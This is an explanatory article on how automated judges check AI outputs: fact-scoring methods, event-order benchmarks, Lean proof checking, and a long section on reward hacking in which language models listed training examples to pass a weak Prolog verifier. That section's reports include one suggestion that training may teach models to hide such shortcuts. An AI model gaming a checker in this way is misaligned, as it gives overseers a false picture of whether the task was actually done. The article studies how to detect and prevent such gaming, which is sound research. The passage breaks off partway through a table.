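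Some of these errors may have mattered little, because many of the prompts asked for general advice, such as how to manage time better. Much stronger models have since replaced all five judges. The test also has no category for swapped roles, such as a lawyer treating a doctor, so its results on negation and order do not show how well judges detect such swaps.

### Judges with and without the source

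Kumar and colleagues tested newer judges, mostly on errors that people had marked in real outputs. They compared the same judge with and without the material that the output had to respect. Their seven datasets cover the following tasks:

- answering questions, summarising and describing data from supplied passages (RAGTruth)
- translation (WMT-MQM)
- news summaries (FRANK)
- following instructions (IFEval)
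- question answering, dialogue and summarisation (HaluEval)
- checking single claims against a document (LLM-AggreFact)
- arithmetic word problems (GSM8K).

On 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had balanced accuracies between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source document, where chance is 0.5, and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Accuracy therefore depended far more on whether the judge had the document than on which model was used, although the most expensive model cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest.

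The effect of showing the judge the source varied across datasets. Balanced accuracy rose only from 0.614 to 0.639 on HaluEval's dialogues and from 0.689 to 0.700 on summaries of long documents. On two sets of translations from English, the share of errors the judge found fell by 7 to 11 percentage points when it could see the original sentence.

Feedback from a judge that hasn't seen the source could also make outputs worse. In one experiment, a judge criticised models' answers without seeing the instructions, and the models then revised those answers. The share of requirements met fell from 84% to 70%. When the researchers only told the models to revise, the share rose to 87%.

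A judge may not need the whole source. On RAGTruth, a judge given only the most relevant 11% of the text kept 98% of its ability to find errors. This may not hold for errors of order, because to find them the judge needs the passages about both events and some indication of which came first. The overall scores combine many kinds of error, so we cannot tell from them how the judges handled order, negation or swapped roles.

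### FActScore and its blind spot

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, introduced a widely used way to check long texts against a source. It has three steps:

1. A language model splits the text into atomic facts, which are short sentences with one piece of information each.
2. A person or a language model checks each fact against a trusted source, such as Wikipedia.
3. The score is the share of facts that the source supports.

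For a text *y* with a list of atomic facts *A*, the score is

FActScore(*y*) = (number of facts in *A* that the source supports) / |*A*|.

This is the text equivalent of asking one question per atom of an image prompt. Min and colleagues wanted a finer measure than a verdict on each sentence, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. Human evaluators scored biographies by InstructGPT at 42.5%, ChatGPT at 58.3% and the search-based PerplexityAI at 71.5%. An automated version estimated such scores with an error below 2% by retrieving passages and having a language model check each fact against them.

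The formula gives every fact the same weight and takes no account of the order of the facts. Suppose this is the true account of an accident:

*An inspector reported cracks in the bridge. The council closed the bridge to traffic. A lorry drove onto the bridge. One span collapsed.*

Another report contains the same four sentences in a different order:

*A lorry drove onto the bridge. One span collapsed. An inspector reported cracks in the bridge. The council closed the bridge to traffic.*

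In the true account, the council acted on a warning and the lorry drove onto a closed bridge. The second report suggests that nobody found the cracks or closed the bridge until it was too late. FActScore splits both reports into the same four facts, so both score 100% if the checker confirms each one.

### MontageLie

*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces MontageLie, a benchmark of false accounts made from true statements. In the paper's example, Mike is violent towards Amy, who then leaves him and goes out with John. The false version puts the outing first, so it appears to have provoked the violence.

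The benchmark starts from 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes, each paired with the longer text it summarises. Zheng and colleagues made the false versions in three steps:

1. GPT-4o mini split the summary into a list of events in the order they happened.
2. A program shuffled the list by a chosen amount.
3. GPT-4o mini wrote a new summary from the shuffled list, one event at a time. At each step, the instructions stated that the new event happened after the ones already in the text. When the model received the whole list at once, it often failed to keep the shuffled order.

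The amount of shuffling is the share of event pairs whose order is reversed. For *n* events,

*D* = (number of reversed pairs) / (*n*(*n* − 1)/2).

In the bridge example, the order changes from 1, 2, 3, 4 to 3, 4, 1, 2. Four of the six pairs are reversed, so *D* is 0.67. MontageLie has four levels of difficulty, from "easy", where *D* is between 0.80 and 0.90, to "extreme", where it is between 0.05 and 0.15. Less shuffling makes the false version harder to distinguish from the true one. People checked 200 of the false texts and found that at least 96% at every level changed the meaning, and at least 98% kept the events intact.

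Each judge received the long source text and one summary. Ten language models and three versions of ROUGE, a measure of word overlap, scored the summary as a whole. AlignScore and two versions of SummaC checked it sentence by sentence, and FActScore checked it one atomic fact at a time. The table shows each judge's AUROC in percent, which measures how well it separated true summaries from false ones. Guessing gives 50%.

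| Judge | Unit checked | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Whole text | 68.8 | 66.4 | 63.2 | 58.6 | 64.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | Whole text | 65.8 | 65.8 | 63.1 | 59.2 | 63.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Whole text | 61.1 | 60.9 | 58.4 | 54.4 | 58.7 |
| AlignScore | Sentence | 56.5 | 56.9 | 56.8 | 56.3 | 56.6 |
| FActScore with GPT-4o mini | Atomic fact | 50.9 | 51.1 | 50.2 | 49.7 | 50.5 |

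No existing judge averaged more than 65%. FActScore performed at chance, as expected from its formula. The same model did nearly 14 points better when it read the whole summary, so splitting the text removed information that the model could partly use.

These results do not show how well current frontier models would do. GPT-4o mini was already a small model in 2025, and the other judges were open-weight models with at most 70 billion parameters. The length of the source texts, which averaged about 4,200 words, also made the task harder.

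Zheng and colleagues also had GPT-4o mini retell the summaries using devices such as flashbacks, while keeping the meaning the same. The judges' scores barely changed, which the researchers interpret as robustness to different ways of telling a story. But the judges were also poor at separating true and false versions, so the stable scores could also mean that they paid little attention to order.

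### Checking the order of events with DoveScore

Zheng and colleagues' own method, DoveScore, adds a check on order to the check on facts. A language model first separates events, such as a resignation, from descriptive facts that do not depend on order, such as octopuses having three hearts. It then checks every fact against the source. Finally, it sorts the confirmed events twice, once by their order in the source and once by their order in the text under review. The score is

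DoveScore = α · *S*_E · *S*_O + (1 − α) · *S*_D,

where *S*_E is the share of events that are correct, *S*_D is the share of descriptive facts that are correct, and α is the share of all facts that are events. The order score, *S*_O, is 1 − *D*, with *D* measured between the two sorted lists.

The reordered bridge report contains only events, all of them correct, so it scores 1 · 1 · (1 − 0.67) = 0.33, while the true account scores 1. If both reports also contained four correct descriptive facts, such as the length of the bridge, α would be 0.5 and the false report would score 0.67. Correct details can therefore partly offset a serious error in the score, as they can with the arithmetic mean for images.

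The formula also treats all reversed pairs alike. If a report swapped only the closure and the lorry's arrival, it would imply that the driver had entered an open bridge, but it would still score 0.83. Swapping two unrelated events would lower the score by the same amount. A better order score would need to account for which events are related.

DoveScore averaged 65.3% on MontageLie with GPT-4o mini, 8.6 points more than AlignScore, the best earlier method that checks a text piece by piece, and 14.8 points more than FActScore with the same model. But this is only one point more than GPT-4o mini scored by reading the whole summary, and at the extreme level DoveScore did slightly worse (57.9% compared with 58.6%). The order check therefore mostly recovers the performance lost by splitting the summary into pieces. DoveScore does make it possible to tell whether a low score comes from a false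 fact or a false order.

Zheng and colleagues say the sorting step most needs improvement. It sorts all the events at once to save computation, but comparing them in pairs might be more accurate. Sorting is also difficult when a text uses flashbacks, because the text then mentions events in a different order from the one in which it claims they happened.

DoveScore represents order but not cause. A report could list the four bridge events correctly and add that the span collapsed because the council had closed the bridge. The order score would still be 1, and the error would count only if the language model extracted the causal claim as a separate fact.

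### Two people in one biography

True facts about different people can also mislead when they are presented as facts about one person. This is a binding error, like assigning a colour to the wrong object. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) gives the example of a biography of Dick Hanley written by Llama-13b-chat, which gives his birth year as 1936 and his death year as 1970. The birth date belongs to a swimmer and the death date to an American football figure of the same name. Wikipedia supports each fact about one of the two men, so the biography has a FActScore of 100%.

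Chiang and Lee's remedy, D-FActScore, adds two steps. It first groups the facts a reader would take to be about the same person. It then finds the Wikipedia page that best matches each group and checks all the group's facts against that page alone. A biography that clearly distinguishes two people with the same name forms two groups and loses no marks for covering both.

The test used 500 names, each shared by several people on Wikipedia. Language models wrote biographies from retrieved passages that often covered more than one person with the same name. Human annotators then scored 100 biographies from each of three models both ways.

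| Model | FActScore (%) | D-FActScore (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3 | 92.1 |
| Tulu-v2-13b | 91.9 | 83.2 |
| Llama-13b-chat | 94.8 | 78.4 |

The change reversed the ranking of the two weaker models. Llama tended to copy sentences from the retrieved passages, which kept its individual facts accurate, so FActScore ranked it above Tulu even though it merged different people more often.

An automated version, in which GPT-3.5 forms the groups, ranked the three models in the same order as people did but was more lenient. It gave Llama 86.4%, which was 8.9 points below Llama's automated FActScore, while the drop in the human ratings was 16.4 points. It was good at working out how many people a biography appeared to describe, so much of the leniency probably came from later steps, such as checking the facts.

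D-FActScore can still give a fairly high score to a biography that merges different people. One text combined facts about three men called John Hemming and scored 71%, because most of the facts fitted the man the method had selected. The method also ignores order and cause. Chiang and Lee illustrate this with a sentence that states Mount Fuji's height and Tokyo's population of 14 million correctly, but gives the first as the reason for the second without justification.

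### Keeping relations while splitting the text

Some newer methods still split the text but record more of what connects its parts. Many start from triples of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (council, closed, bridge). A triple records who did what to whom, so swapping the subject and object produces a different fact that a judge can check. A triple does not record when or why something happened.

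*Zero-resource Hallucination Detection for Text Generation* (2024) connects related triples in a graph. A neural network passes information along the connections, so the assessment of a triple can depend on its neighbours. HRKG-HD, a later method presented at ACL 2026, builds on this approach with hyper-relational facts, which attach further details to a triple, including conditions such as a date. Each fact still centres on one triple, so a relation between two complete events fits this form less naturally.

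*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) uses the same kind of fact without the graph. A language model extracts a base triple and adds qualifiers for details such as time, place, cause or sequence. "The council closed the bridge after one span collapsed" could become (council, closed, bridge) with the qualifier (after, the collapse of one span). If the source supports the closure but not the sequence, the judge can confirm the triple and reject the qualifier. Each triple and each qualifier counts as one unit, and the score is the share of units that the source supports, so this sentence would score 50%.

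That works when the text states the relation. The reordered bridge report never uses "after" or "because", and readers infer the order of events from how the sentences are arranged. Unless the language model also infers this order and records it as a qualifier, TriQua would check the same four true facts as FActScore. Qualifiers also cannot modify other qualifiers, so a chain such as "the council closed the bridge because an inspector had found cracks after a flood" needs more than one fact.

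| Method | Relations it represents | Relations it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore | Only those within a single fact | Identity across facts, order, cause |
| D-FActScore | Which facts belong to the same person | Order, cause |
| DoveScore | The order of events | Identity across facts, cause |
| TriQua | Time, place, cause and sequence stated with a fact | Identity across facts, order implied by arrangement |

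TriQua's scores correlated strongly with human scores on 157 ChatGPT biographies (0.89 to 0.91, depending on the language model used). However, the human scores were the share of atomic facts that people had marked as supported, so a method could match them perfectly and still accept every reordered story.

A test of whether the extracted facts preserved the original text's meaning gives better evidence that the qualifiers help. On long answers about subjects such as psychology and virology, a language-model judge classified 98.5% of TriQua's facts as following from the text, compared with 92.9% for RefChecker, which uses plain triples.

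Short claims were best checked whole. With Qwen3.5-397B, the largest model of its family in the test, checking each claim whole gave an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 86.2%, compared with 85.9% for TriQua and 81.1% for RefChecker. With a smaller Qwen model, the gap was wider, with whole-claim checking at 87.6% and TriQua at 83.5%. TriQua scored lower mainly because it rejected correct claims, since it rejected a whole claim if the judge rejected any part of it. Liu and colleagues examined 50 of the smaller model's errors and found that many came from excessive strictness, though others reflected wrong or ambiguous labels in the benchmark.

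## A logic checker that accepted lists instead of rules

A program that applies logical rules exactly cannot misread a text the way a language model can, but it will still accept bad answers if its test is weaker than the task. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied a logic checker with this weakness in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*. Language models had to find a general rule that explained a set of examples, but some listed the examples instead, and the checker accepted the lists.

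### Eastbound and westbound trains

The tasks come from SLR-Bench, a benchmark that Helff, Omar and colleagues (2025) introduced in *SLR*. Each task describes several trains and the cars they consist of, with details such as colour, length and load. Half the trains are labelled eastbound and half westbound. The model must write the shortest rule that separates the two groups, in the logic programming language Prolog. The rule "a train is eastbound if it has a red car" looks like this:

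eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, C), car_color(C, red).

The sign ":-" means "if", the comma means "and", and the capital letters stand for any train and any car. The first of the 20 levels has two trains per task and a rule with one condition. The last has 32 trains per task, with five or six cars each, and a rule with five conditions.

The checker runs the model's answer together with the facts about the trains. It accepts the answer if "eastbound" follows for every eastbound train and for no westbound one. It does not compare the answer with the rule that generated the task, because that would reject correct rules that are written differently, for instance with their conditions in another order. *SLR* describes the checker as a "perfect symbolic judge".

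However, Prolog also accepts plain facts. The line "eastbound(train0)." means that one particular train is eastbound, and a list of such lines gives every train the right label without any rule.

### Why a rule survives renaming

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues detect these lists with a method they call isomorphic perturbation testing, which checks each answer twice. Let *B* be the facts about the trains, *E*⁺ the statements that the eastbound trains are eastbound, *E*⁻ the false statements that the westbound trains are eastbound, and *H* the model's answer.

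- The extensional test requires that *B* and *H* together imply every statement in *E*⁺ and none in *E*⁻.
- The isomorphic test gives every train and car a new name throughout *B*, *E*⁺ and *E*⁻, then applies the same requirement. Attributes such as "red" keep their names, and *H* stays exactly as the model wrote it.

An answer that passes the first test and fails the second counts as a shortcut.

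Suppose train0 has a red car and is eastbound, while train1 has a blue car and is westbound. Renaming turns train0 into t1 and train1 into t2. The table shows whether each answer implies that a train is eastbound.

| Answer | train0 (east) | train1 (west) | t1 (east) | t2 (west) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A train with a red car is eastbound | Yes | No | Yes | No | Passes both tests |
| train0 is eastbound | Yes | No | No | No | Fails the second test |

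The rule still works because t1 has a red car. The list contains nothing about t1, so it no longer covers the eastbound train.

Some lists are harder to recognise. GPT-5 answered one task with the rule "a train is eastbound if it contains car0_1, or …, or car10_1". This rule has the required "if" and a variable for the train, so a check of its form would pass it. But each car belongs to only one train, so naming the cars amounts to naming the trains, and renaming exposes this kind of list too.

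Helff and colleagues suggest that training may have encouraged models to conceal the shortcut. A simpler possible explanation is that the model was just following the SLR-Bench prompt, which asks for a rule in this form. The researchers could not see GPT-5's reasoning, and they acknowledge that their test cannot show whether a model chose the shortcut deliberately.

Unlike many of the remedies in earlier sections, renaming catches more errors without rejecting more correct outputs. A general rule about colours, lengths and loads gives the same result whatever the trains are called, so the second test does not reject it.

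### Which models gave lists

Helff and colleagues tested 16 model settings on 1,000 tasks, 50 from each level. The table shows nine of those settings. The hard tasks are the 250 from the last five levels. A task counts as solved only if the answer passes both tests.

| Model | Hard tasks solved (%) | Shortcuts, hard tasks | Shortcuts, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Mini, high effort | 44 | 59 | 83 |
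| GPT-5 Mini, medium effort | 23 | 18 | 32 |
| GPT-5 Mini, low effort | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 3 | 184 | 368 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 2 | 7 | 13 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With the extensional test alone, shortcuts would have put GPT-5 Nano ahead of GPT-5 on the hard tasks, with pass rates of about 77% and 50%, even though GPT-5 found far more real rules.

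Helff and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check of each answer determines the reward. Every model that gave lists had this training, or presumably had it. The eight models without it, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and three Ministral models, gave none. Olmo 3 32B gave no lists, but Olmo 3.1 32B, which had more of this training, gave 13.

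This comparison is weaker than it looks. OpenAI does not publish its training methods in detail, so the paper has to assume which of its models had such training. The models also differ in ability and in how long they reason.

Training with verifiable rewards may make shortcuts possible, but it does not make them inevitable, and later results point to a more specific cause. AIML-TUDA's *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard*, maintained by the researchers' group, covers 56 model settings. OpenAI's models, including its open-weight GPT-OSS series, produced about 97% of the shortcuts, and o3-mini alone produced 140. No model from another developer produced more than 13, and most of the Gemini, GLM and Kimi models produced none, although many of them are also reasoning models. Gemini 3 Flash solved almost as many tasks as GPT-5 without taking any shortcuts. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini also produced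 none.

### Harder tasks and more reasoning

Shortcuts were much more common on hard tasks. Helff and colleagues count 40 in the ten easier levels and 458 in the ten harder ones, though their table adds up to 41 and 459. GPT-5 Nano accounts for almost three quarters of the total, so the trend largely reflects that one model.

Part of the increase in lists is unavoidable, because a list is only needed when the model fails to find a real rule, and it fails more often on harder tasks. GPT-5 Nano left 65 tasks unsolved in levels 6 to 10 and gave a list for 57% of them. In levels 16 to 20, it left about 242 unsolved and gave a list for 76%. The growth in unsolved tasks explains more of the rise in lists than the higher percentage does.

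Raising reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers, had a similar effect on GPT-5 Mini. The model took 0 shortcuts at low effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high (83 in the paper's table). Helff and colleagues suggest that the model may use the extra computation to find and exploit weaknesses in the checker. But GPT-5 Mini also solved about 250 more tasks with a real rule at high effort than at low, three times the increase in shortcuts.

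The pattern does not hold for every model. On the leaderboard, GPT-5 Nano produced 70 shortcuts at low effort, 368 at medium and 325 at high. GPT-OSS 120B produced 4, 57 and 11. GPT-OSS 120B also solved more tasks at high effort, which may be why it used lists less often there.

### Training against each test

None of these comparisons shows that a weak checker causes shortcuts, so Helff and colleagues ran a training experiment in which only the checker differed. They trained two copies of a seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on SLR-Bench for about 500 steps, rewarding one based on the extensional test and the other based on the isomorphic test. Throughout training, they scored both copies on both tests, with a maximum reward of 10.

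In the first run, the two scores rose together until about step 250. The extensional score then kept climbing while the isomorphic score levelled off, and they ended about 3.5 points apart. If each answer earned either 0 or 10, about 35% of the answers were shortcuts at that point. In the second run, the gap stayed close to zero.

This is much stronger evidence than the comparison between models, because the two copies had the same starting point and tasks. It shows that rewarding lists can teach a model to produce them, and that withholding the reward can prevent it. It does not show where the shortcuts in GPT-5 Nano came from, since nobody outside OpenAI knows which checkers its training used. The experiment also used a fairly small model, with only one run per checker, and all the results come from one task domain, classifying trains. Helff and colleagues leave open whether the results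 extend to other kinds of reasoning, such as mathematics.

### A correct check of a weaker requirement

The checker's logic was correct, since the statement "train0 is eastbound" gives train0 the right label. But the prompt specified a short rule, and the checker tested only the labels. Whether an acceptance is false therefore depends on what the developer meant to require. Gupta and Joshi make the same point about mathematics, where a right answer reached through flawed steps is a false acceptance only if the reward is supposed to reflect valid reasoning. A related problem arises in proof checking when a formal statement does not express the intended one.

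The isomorphic test is also weaker than the task. Suppose the true rule is "has a car with a full wall", but a model answers that a train is eastbound if it has a short red car with two wheels, or a long white car carrying a barrel, and so on, with one description for each eastbound train. This answer is still a list, though it contains no names, and it passes both tests if no westbound train fits any of the descriptions. The small gap in the second training run cannot rule out such answers, because it only measures dependence on names.

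A rule's length may help show whether it is general or just lists the given cases. *INDUCTION* (Batzoglou, 2026) gave models the similar task of writing a logical formula to explain which objects in several small artificial worlds belonged to an unknown category. Compact formulas generalised far better to held-out examples than bloated ones that merely fitted the given worlds. SLR-Bench prompts models for the shortest rule, but neither test measures length.

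A developer could instead test each rule on new trains, which the benchmark's generator can label using the hidden rule. This would catch most lists of descriptions, but it could also reject reasonable answers. If the only eastbound train has a short red car and the only westbound train has a long blue one, both "has a red car" and "has a short car" fit the evidence. A test on new trains would reject one of them, though the model could not have determined from the examples which was right. The stricter test is fair only when the examples are enough to determine the rule.

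### Weak tests for computer programs

A weak checker does not always produce this result. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied a checker whose gaps arose naturally. It consisted of the tests in MBPP, a widely used set of short Python programming tasks. Each task has about three tests, and some wrong programs pass all of them. A later project, MBPP+, added about 105 tests per task.

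Zhang trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 250 tasks for 400 steps, using either the original tests or the additional ones as the reward. Everything else was the same, and each version had five runs. Zhang preregistered the study, fixing the main hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data.

Training reward was 8.37 percentage points higher with the original, weaker tests, but the choice of tests had almost no effect on how well the model programmed. On tasks not used in training, scored with the additional tests, the model trained on the weaker tests was 0.20 points behind. The 90% confidence interval ran from 0.42 points ahead to 0.74 behind, well within the 1.5-point loss that Zhang had set in advance as the largest acceptable.

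About 15% of rewarded programs failed the additional tests, and this share did not clearly grow during training. Zhang examined all 2,821 of those failing programs and found that about 48% were actually wrong. Most of the others failed for reasons such as faulty additional tests, invalid test inputs or time limits. A stricter checker can therefore seem to catch more errors than it does, because some of the outputs it rejects are correct.

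The untrained model already produced many of the same wrong outputs. Zhang concludes that the weak tests mostly rewarded existing mistakes and did not teach the model to exploit the gaps. Two other small models trained for 800 steps also showed no growth in the problem, although the test could have missed a moderate increase in one of them.

### Why the two studies differ

Both experiments show that reward can rise without a matching rise in ability, but the gap between them grows in only one experiment. One likely reason is that listing the trains works on every task, so a model that learns to do it once can use it everywhere. The weaknesses in the programming tests are specific to particular tasks. For example, learning to pass the tests for sorting a list with faulty code gives a model little help with a question about dates.

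How often correct answers appear may also matter. If a correct program and a wrong one in the same group of attempts both pass, they receive the same reward. A wrong program gains an advantage over correct ones only if the group contains no correct program. In Zhang's main experiment, about 12% of the groups with at least one passing program contained no correct one. On a hard train task, real rules are rare, so lists may be the only answers that earn a reward. This would fit the concentration of shortcuts in the harder levels, but neither study tested the explanation directly.

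Model size could also explain the difference. Zhang used models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and makes no claim about larger ones, which may be better at finding a general trick.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested the effect of different errors more directly. They trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and planted errors in an otherwise perfect checker. Rejecting correct answers in a certain format mostly just slowed learning, as random errors do, because the models learned to avoid the format. Wrong acceptances that followed a pattern did more lasting damage:

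- When the checker accepted answers close to the right one, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer by about step 50. The models then had little reason to improve, and their accuracy levelled off below that of models trained with a perfect checker.
- When it accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the models began their answers with that word and still did most of the arithmetic properly. Accuracy again levelled off too low.
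- The keyword "python", mentioned earlier, caused a collapse because the models wrote code and made up its output instead of doing the arithmetic.

The error rate at the start did not predict the outcome. Accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer could cause a collapse, while accepting them on both sides caused only a plateau, even though it lets through more wrong answers. A one-sided error probably does more harm because it rewards the model for aiming away from the right answer.

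By this classification, the train checker produced a plateau, because the isomorphic score stopped rising but did not collapse. The model apparently kept the rule-finding ability it had gained.

In their review, Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude that the harm depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the model can find and reproduce the error. They class accepting lists of trains as an exploitable error and the gaps in the programming tests as one the model could not exploit. A checker's error rate on a fixed set of answers is therefore not enough to predict the effects of training against it.

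Their review also shows that the evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family. Only seven tested a defence against exploitable errors during training, each on one task or a few models. One of these defences is the isomorphic test, which applies only where names should not affect the answer.

For programming tasks, checking the tests before training can help. Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the untrained model and measured how many of those that passed the original tests failed the additional ones. The result closely predicted which tasks would later reward faulty programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80, where 1 would be a perfect match. Repairing the tests for the 18 worst tasks would have removed about half of the suspect rewards. But this check can find only errors that the untrained model already makes. In the train experiment, the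 gap opened halfway through training and was visible only because the researchers kept scoring the answers with the stronger test.

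## Proof checkers and the translation into formal statements

A proof checker such as Lean is the strictest kind of symbolic judge. It accepts a theorem only if every step of the proof follows from what came before, whereas the program that accepted lists of trains tested less than the task required. The main risk is mistranslating the original claim, because someone first has to write it in Lean's notation.

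### How Lean checks a proof

*Lean*, a slide deck by the system's creator, Leonardo de Moura, gives a small example. A number *n* is odd if there is a *k* such that *n* = 2*k* + 1. To prove that 3 is odd, one supplies *k* = 1 and a calculation showing that 3 = 2 · 1 + 1. If one supplies *k* = 2 instead, Lean rejects the proof, because 2 · 2 + 1 is 5.

Longer proofs work the same way. A person, a search program or a language model can find the steps, but Lean turns the result into one formal object, and a small program called the kernel checks all of it. Lean rejects a proof that has a missing step or uses a fact before establishing it, whereas the language-model judges that Sun and colleagues tested often passed such solutions.

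The kernel can itself have bugs, and Lean's developers published two reports on such bugs in August 2026. Lean now comes with four additional kernels, so a user can recheck a proof with all of them (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). One of the four has been formally proved consistent. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the official Lean Language Reference, classifies unreviewed AI-written proofs as potentially malicious and recommends a separate tool for checking them.

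### Quantifiers, negation and relations

"Every student read some book" can mean two things:

- ∀*s* ∃*b* Read(*s*, *b*): for each student, there is a book that the student read.
- ∃*b* ∀*s* Read(*s*, *b*): there is one book that all the students read.

Suppose Ana read only *Emma* and Ben read only *Dracula*. Then the first statement is true and the second is false. To prove the first in Lean, one takes an arbitrary student and then names a book, which can depend on the student. To prove the second, one has to name the book before taking an arbitrary student. Neither book works for both students, so no proof of the second statement will pass.

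Formal notation also fixes the scope of a negation, so the two readings of "Every man didn't win" become different formulas. Argument order determines roles, so a proof of Treated(doctor, lawyer) does not prove Treated(lawyer, doctor). An embedding scorer can give a near match a high score, but Lean accepts a proof only if it proves the exact statement.

Lean cannot determine which reading the speaker intended. If all the students read the same book, then each student read some book, so the second statement implies the first, but the first does not imply the second. If the speaker means that the students share a book and the translator writes the first formula, Lean may accept a valid proof of a weaker claim. If the translator makes the opposite mistake, a proof would still establish the intended claim, but the formula might be impossible to prove even if that claim is true.

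### The proofs of VP ≠ VNP

In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP within hours of each other, both with Lean versions. The result concerns two functions of a square matrix, the determinant and the permanent. For a matrix with rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*), the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For larger matrices, both combine products of entries, but only the determinant subtracts some of them.

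Lance Fortnow explains the two classes in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). Roughly, VP contains the polynomials that one can compute with a number of additions and multiplications that grows no faster than some power of *n*. The determinant is in VP. VNP contains sums of exponentially many values of such polynomials, and the permanent is one of its hardest members. Proving that the permanent is not in VP therefore separates the two classes.

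Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent of an *n* × *n* matrix needs at least 2^((log *n*)^(4/3)) operations, up to a constant factor in the exponent. This bound eventually exceeds any fixed power *n*^*c*, because *n*^*c* equals 2^(*c* · log *n*) and (log *n*)^(4/3) grows faster than *c* · log *n* for every *c*. OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3. Aaronson (2026) writes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the Lean versions certify the proofs well beyond what journals normally demand.

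Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* that Anthropic's Lean version has about 73,000 lines in 324 files. To find out what it proves, a mathematician needs to read only the final theorem and the definitions it relies on. One detail to check is which number systems the theorem covers. In systems where 1 + 1 = 0, plus and minus are the same, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to compute. Anthropic's paper is titled "VP ≠ VNP over every field", so its proof needs a different polynomial for those systems, and the Lean theorem has to cover them too.

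Neither Aaronson's post nor Fortnow's describes anyone comparing the Lean theorem with the printed one. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reported on 26 November that no mathematician had yet gone through Anthropic's whole proof by hand. A serious mistranslation is still unlikely, because two companies wrote separate formal versions of a conjecture with standard definitions.

In October, both companies disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve. According to Anthropic's paper, as quoted in Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), AI models compared the Lean proof with the printed one. Other instances of the same models had written the Lean proof, so the writer and the reviewer could misread the printed proof in the same way.

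Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's Lean proof of that result gives a slightly weaker bound than its paper does. He also reports that Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali each wrote a simpler proof. Their proofs support the result without relying on the Lean statement.

### What the formal statement can get wrong

In Lean, 3 − 5 is 0 if the numbers are natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), because subtraction has to return a natural number and none of them are negative.

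Suppose a problem asks for all natural numbers *x* such that *x* − 5 = 0. The answer is 5. If the translator uses Lean's natural-number subtraction, which returns 0 when the true result would be negative, every number from 0 to 5 satisfies the equation. Lean will accept a proof that there are six solutions, and nobody will be able to prove that 5 is the only one. Lean's logic is correct, but as a judge of the original problem it makes both a false acceptance and a false rejection. The translator can avoid both errors by subtracting in the integers.

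Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how to interpret such proofs, gives a similar example. The statement that *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* never equals *c*^*n* for natural numbers when *n* is at least 3 looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

People would notice that mistake because nobody could prove the statement. A translation that is too weak is harder to notice because it has a valid proof. In the extreme case, the translator adds conditions that cannot all be true, such as *x* < 3 and *x* > 5, so Lean accepts a proof of any conclusion.

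Reading the statement can also take a lot of work. Xena reports that a Lean version of the Hodge conjecture needs more than 10,000 lines of new code for the statement alone. The classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom has proved in Lean, depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions. According to the post, the proof's existence is the best evidence that those definitions are right, presumably because a mistake in them would probably have made the theorem false.

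Sometimes the Lean file does not contain the paper's main theorem. About 38 of the 290 papers that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026 had such files, although OpenAI had not claimed that they did contain it. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only a corollary from the paper. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved*, a small website's audit of its own 26 Lean files, likewise found that 13 statements on the site went beyond what the files proved, even though six kernels had accepted all the files.

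A Lean proof can also differ from the written proof it accompanies. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows this for OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. The difference matters when a judge has to grade the written argument, but any valid proof of a faithful formal statement is enough to establish that the theorem is true.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is harder than any computational problem, including the halting problem. This limits what a program can guarantee for all possible texts, but a mathematician can still check a particular statement.

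### Errors by people and by models

In *ReForm*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) had experts review the human-written Lean statements in two benchmarks, miniF2F (school competition problems) and ProofNet (undergraduate theorems). The experts also reviewed translations by ReForm-8B, a model trained to criticise and revise its own work. The table shows the percentage of statements with errors.

| Author of the statements | miniF2F | ProofNet |
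|---|---|---|
| People | 16.4 | 38.5 |
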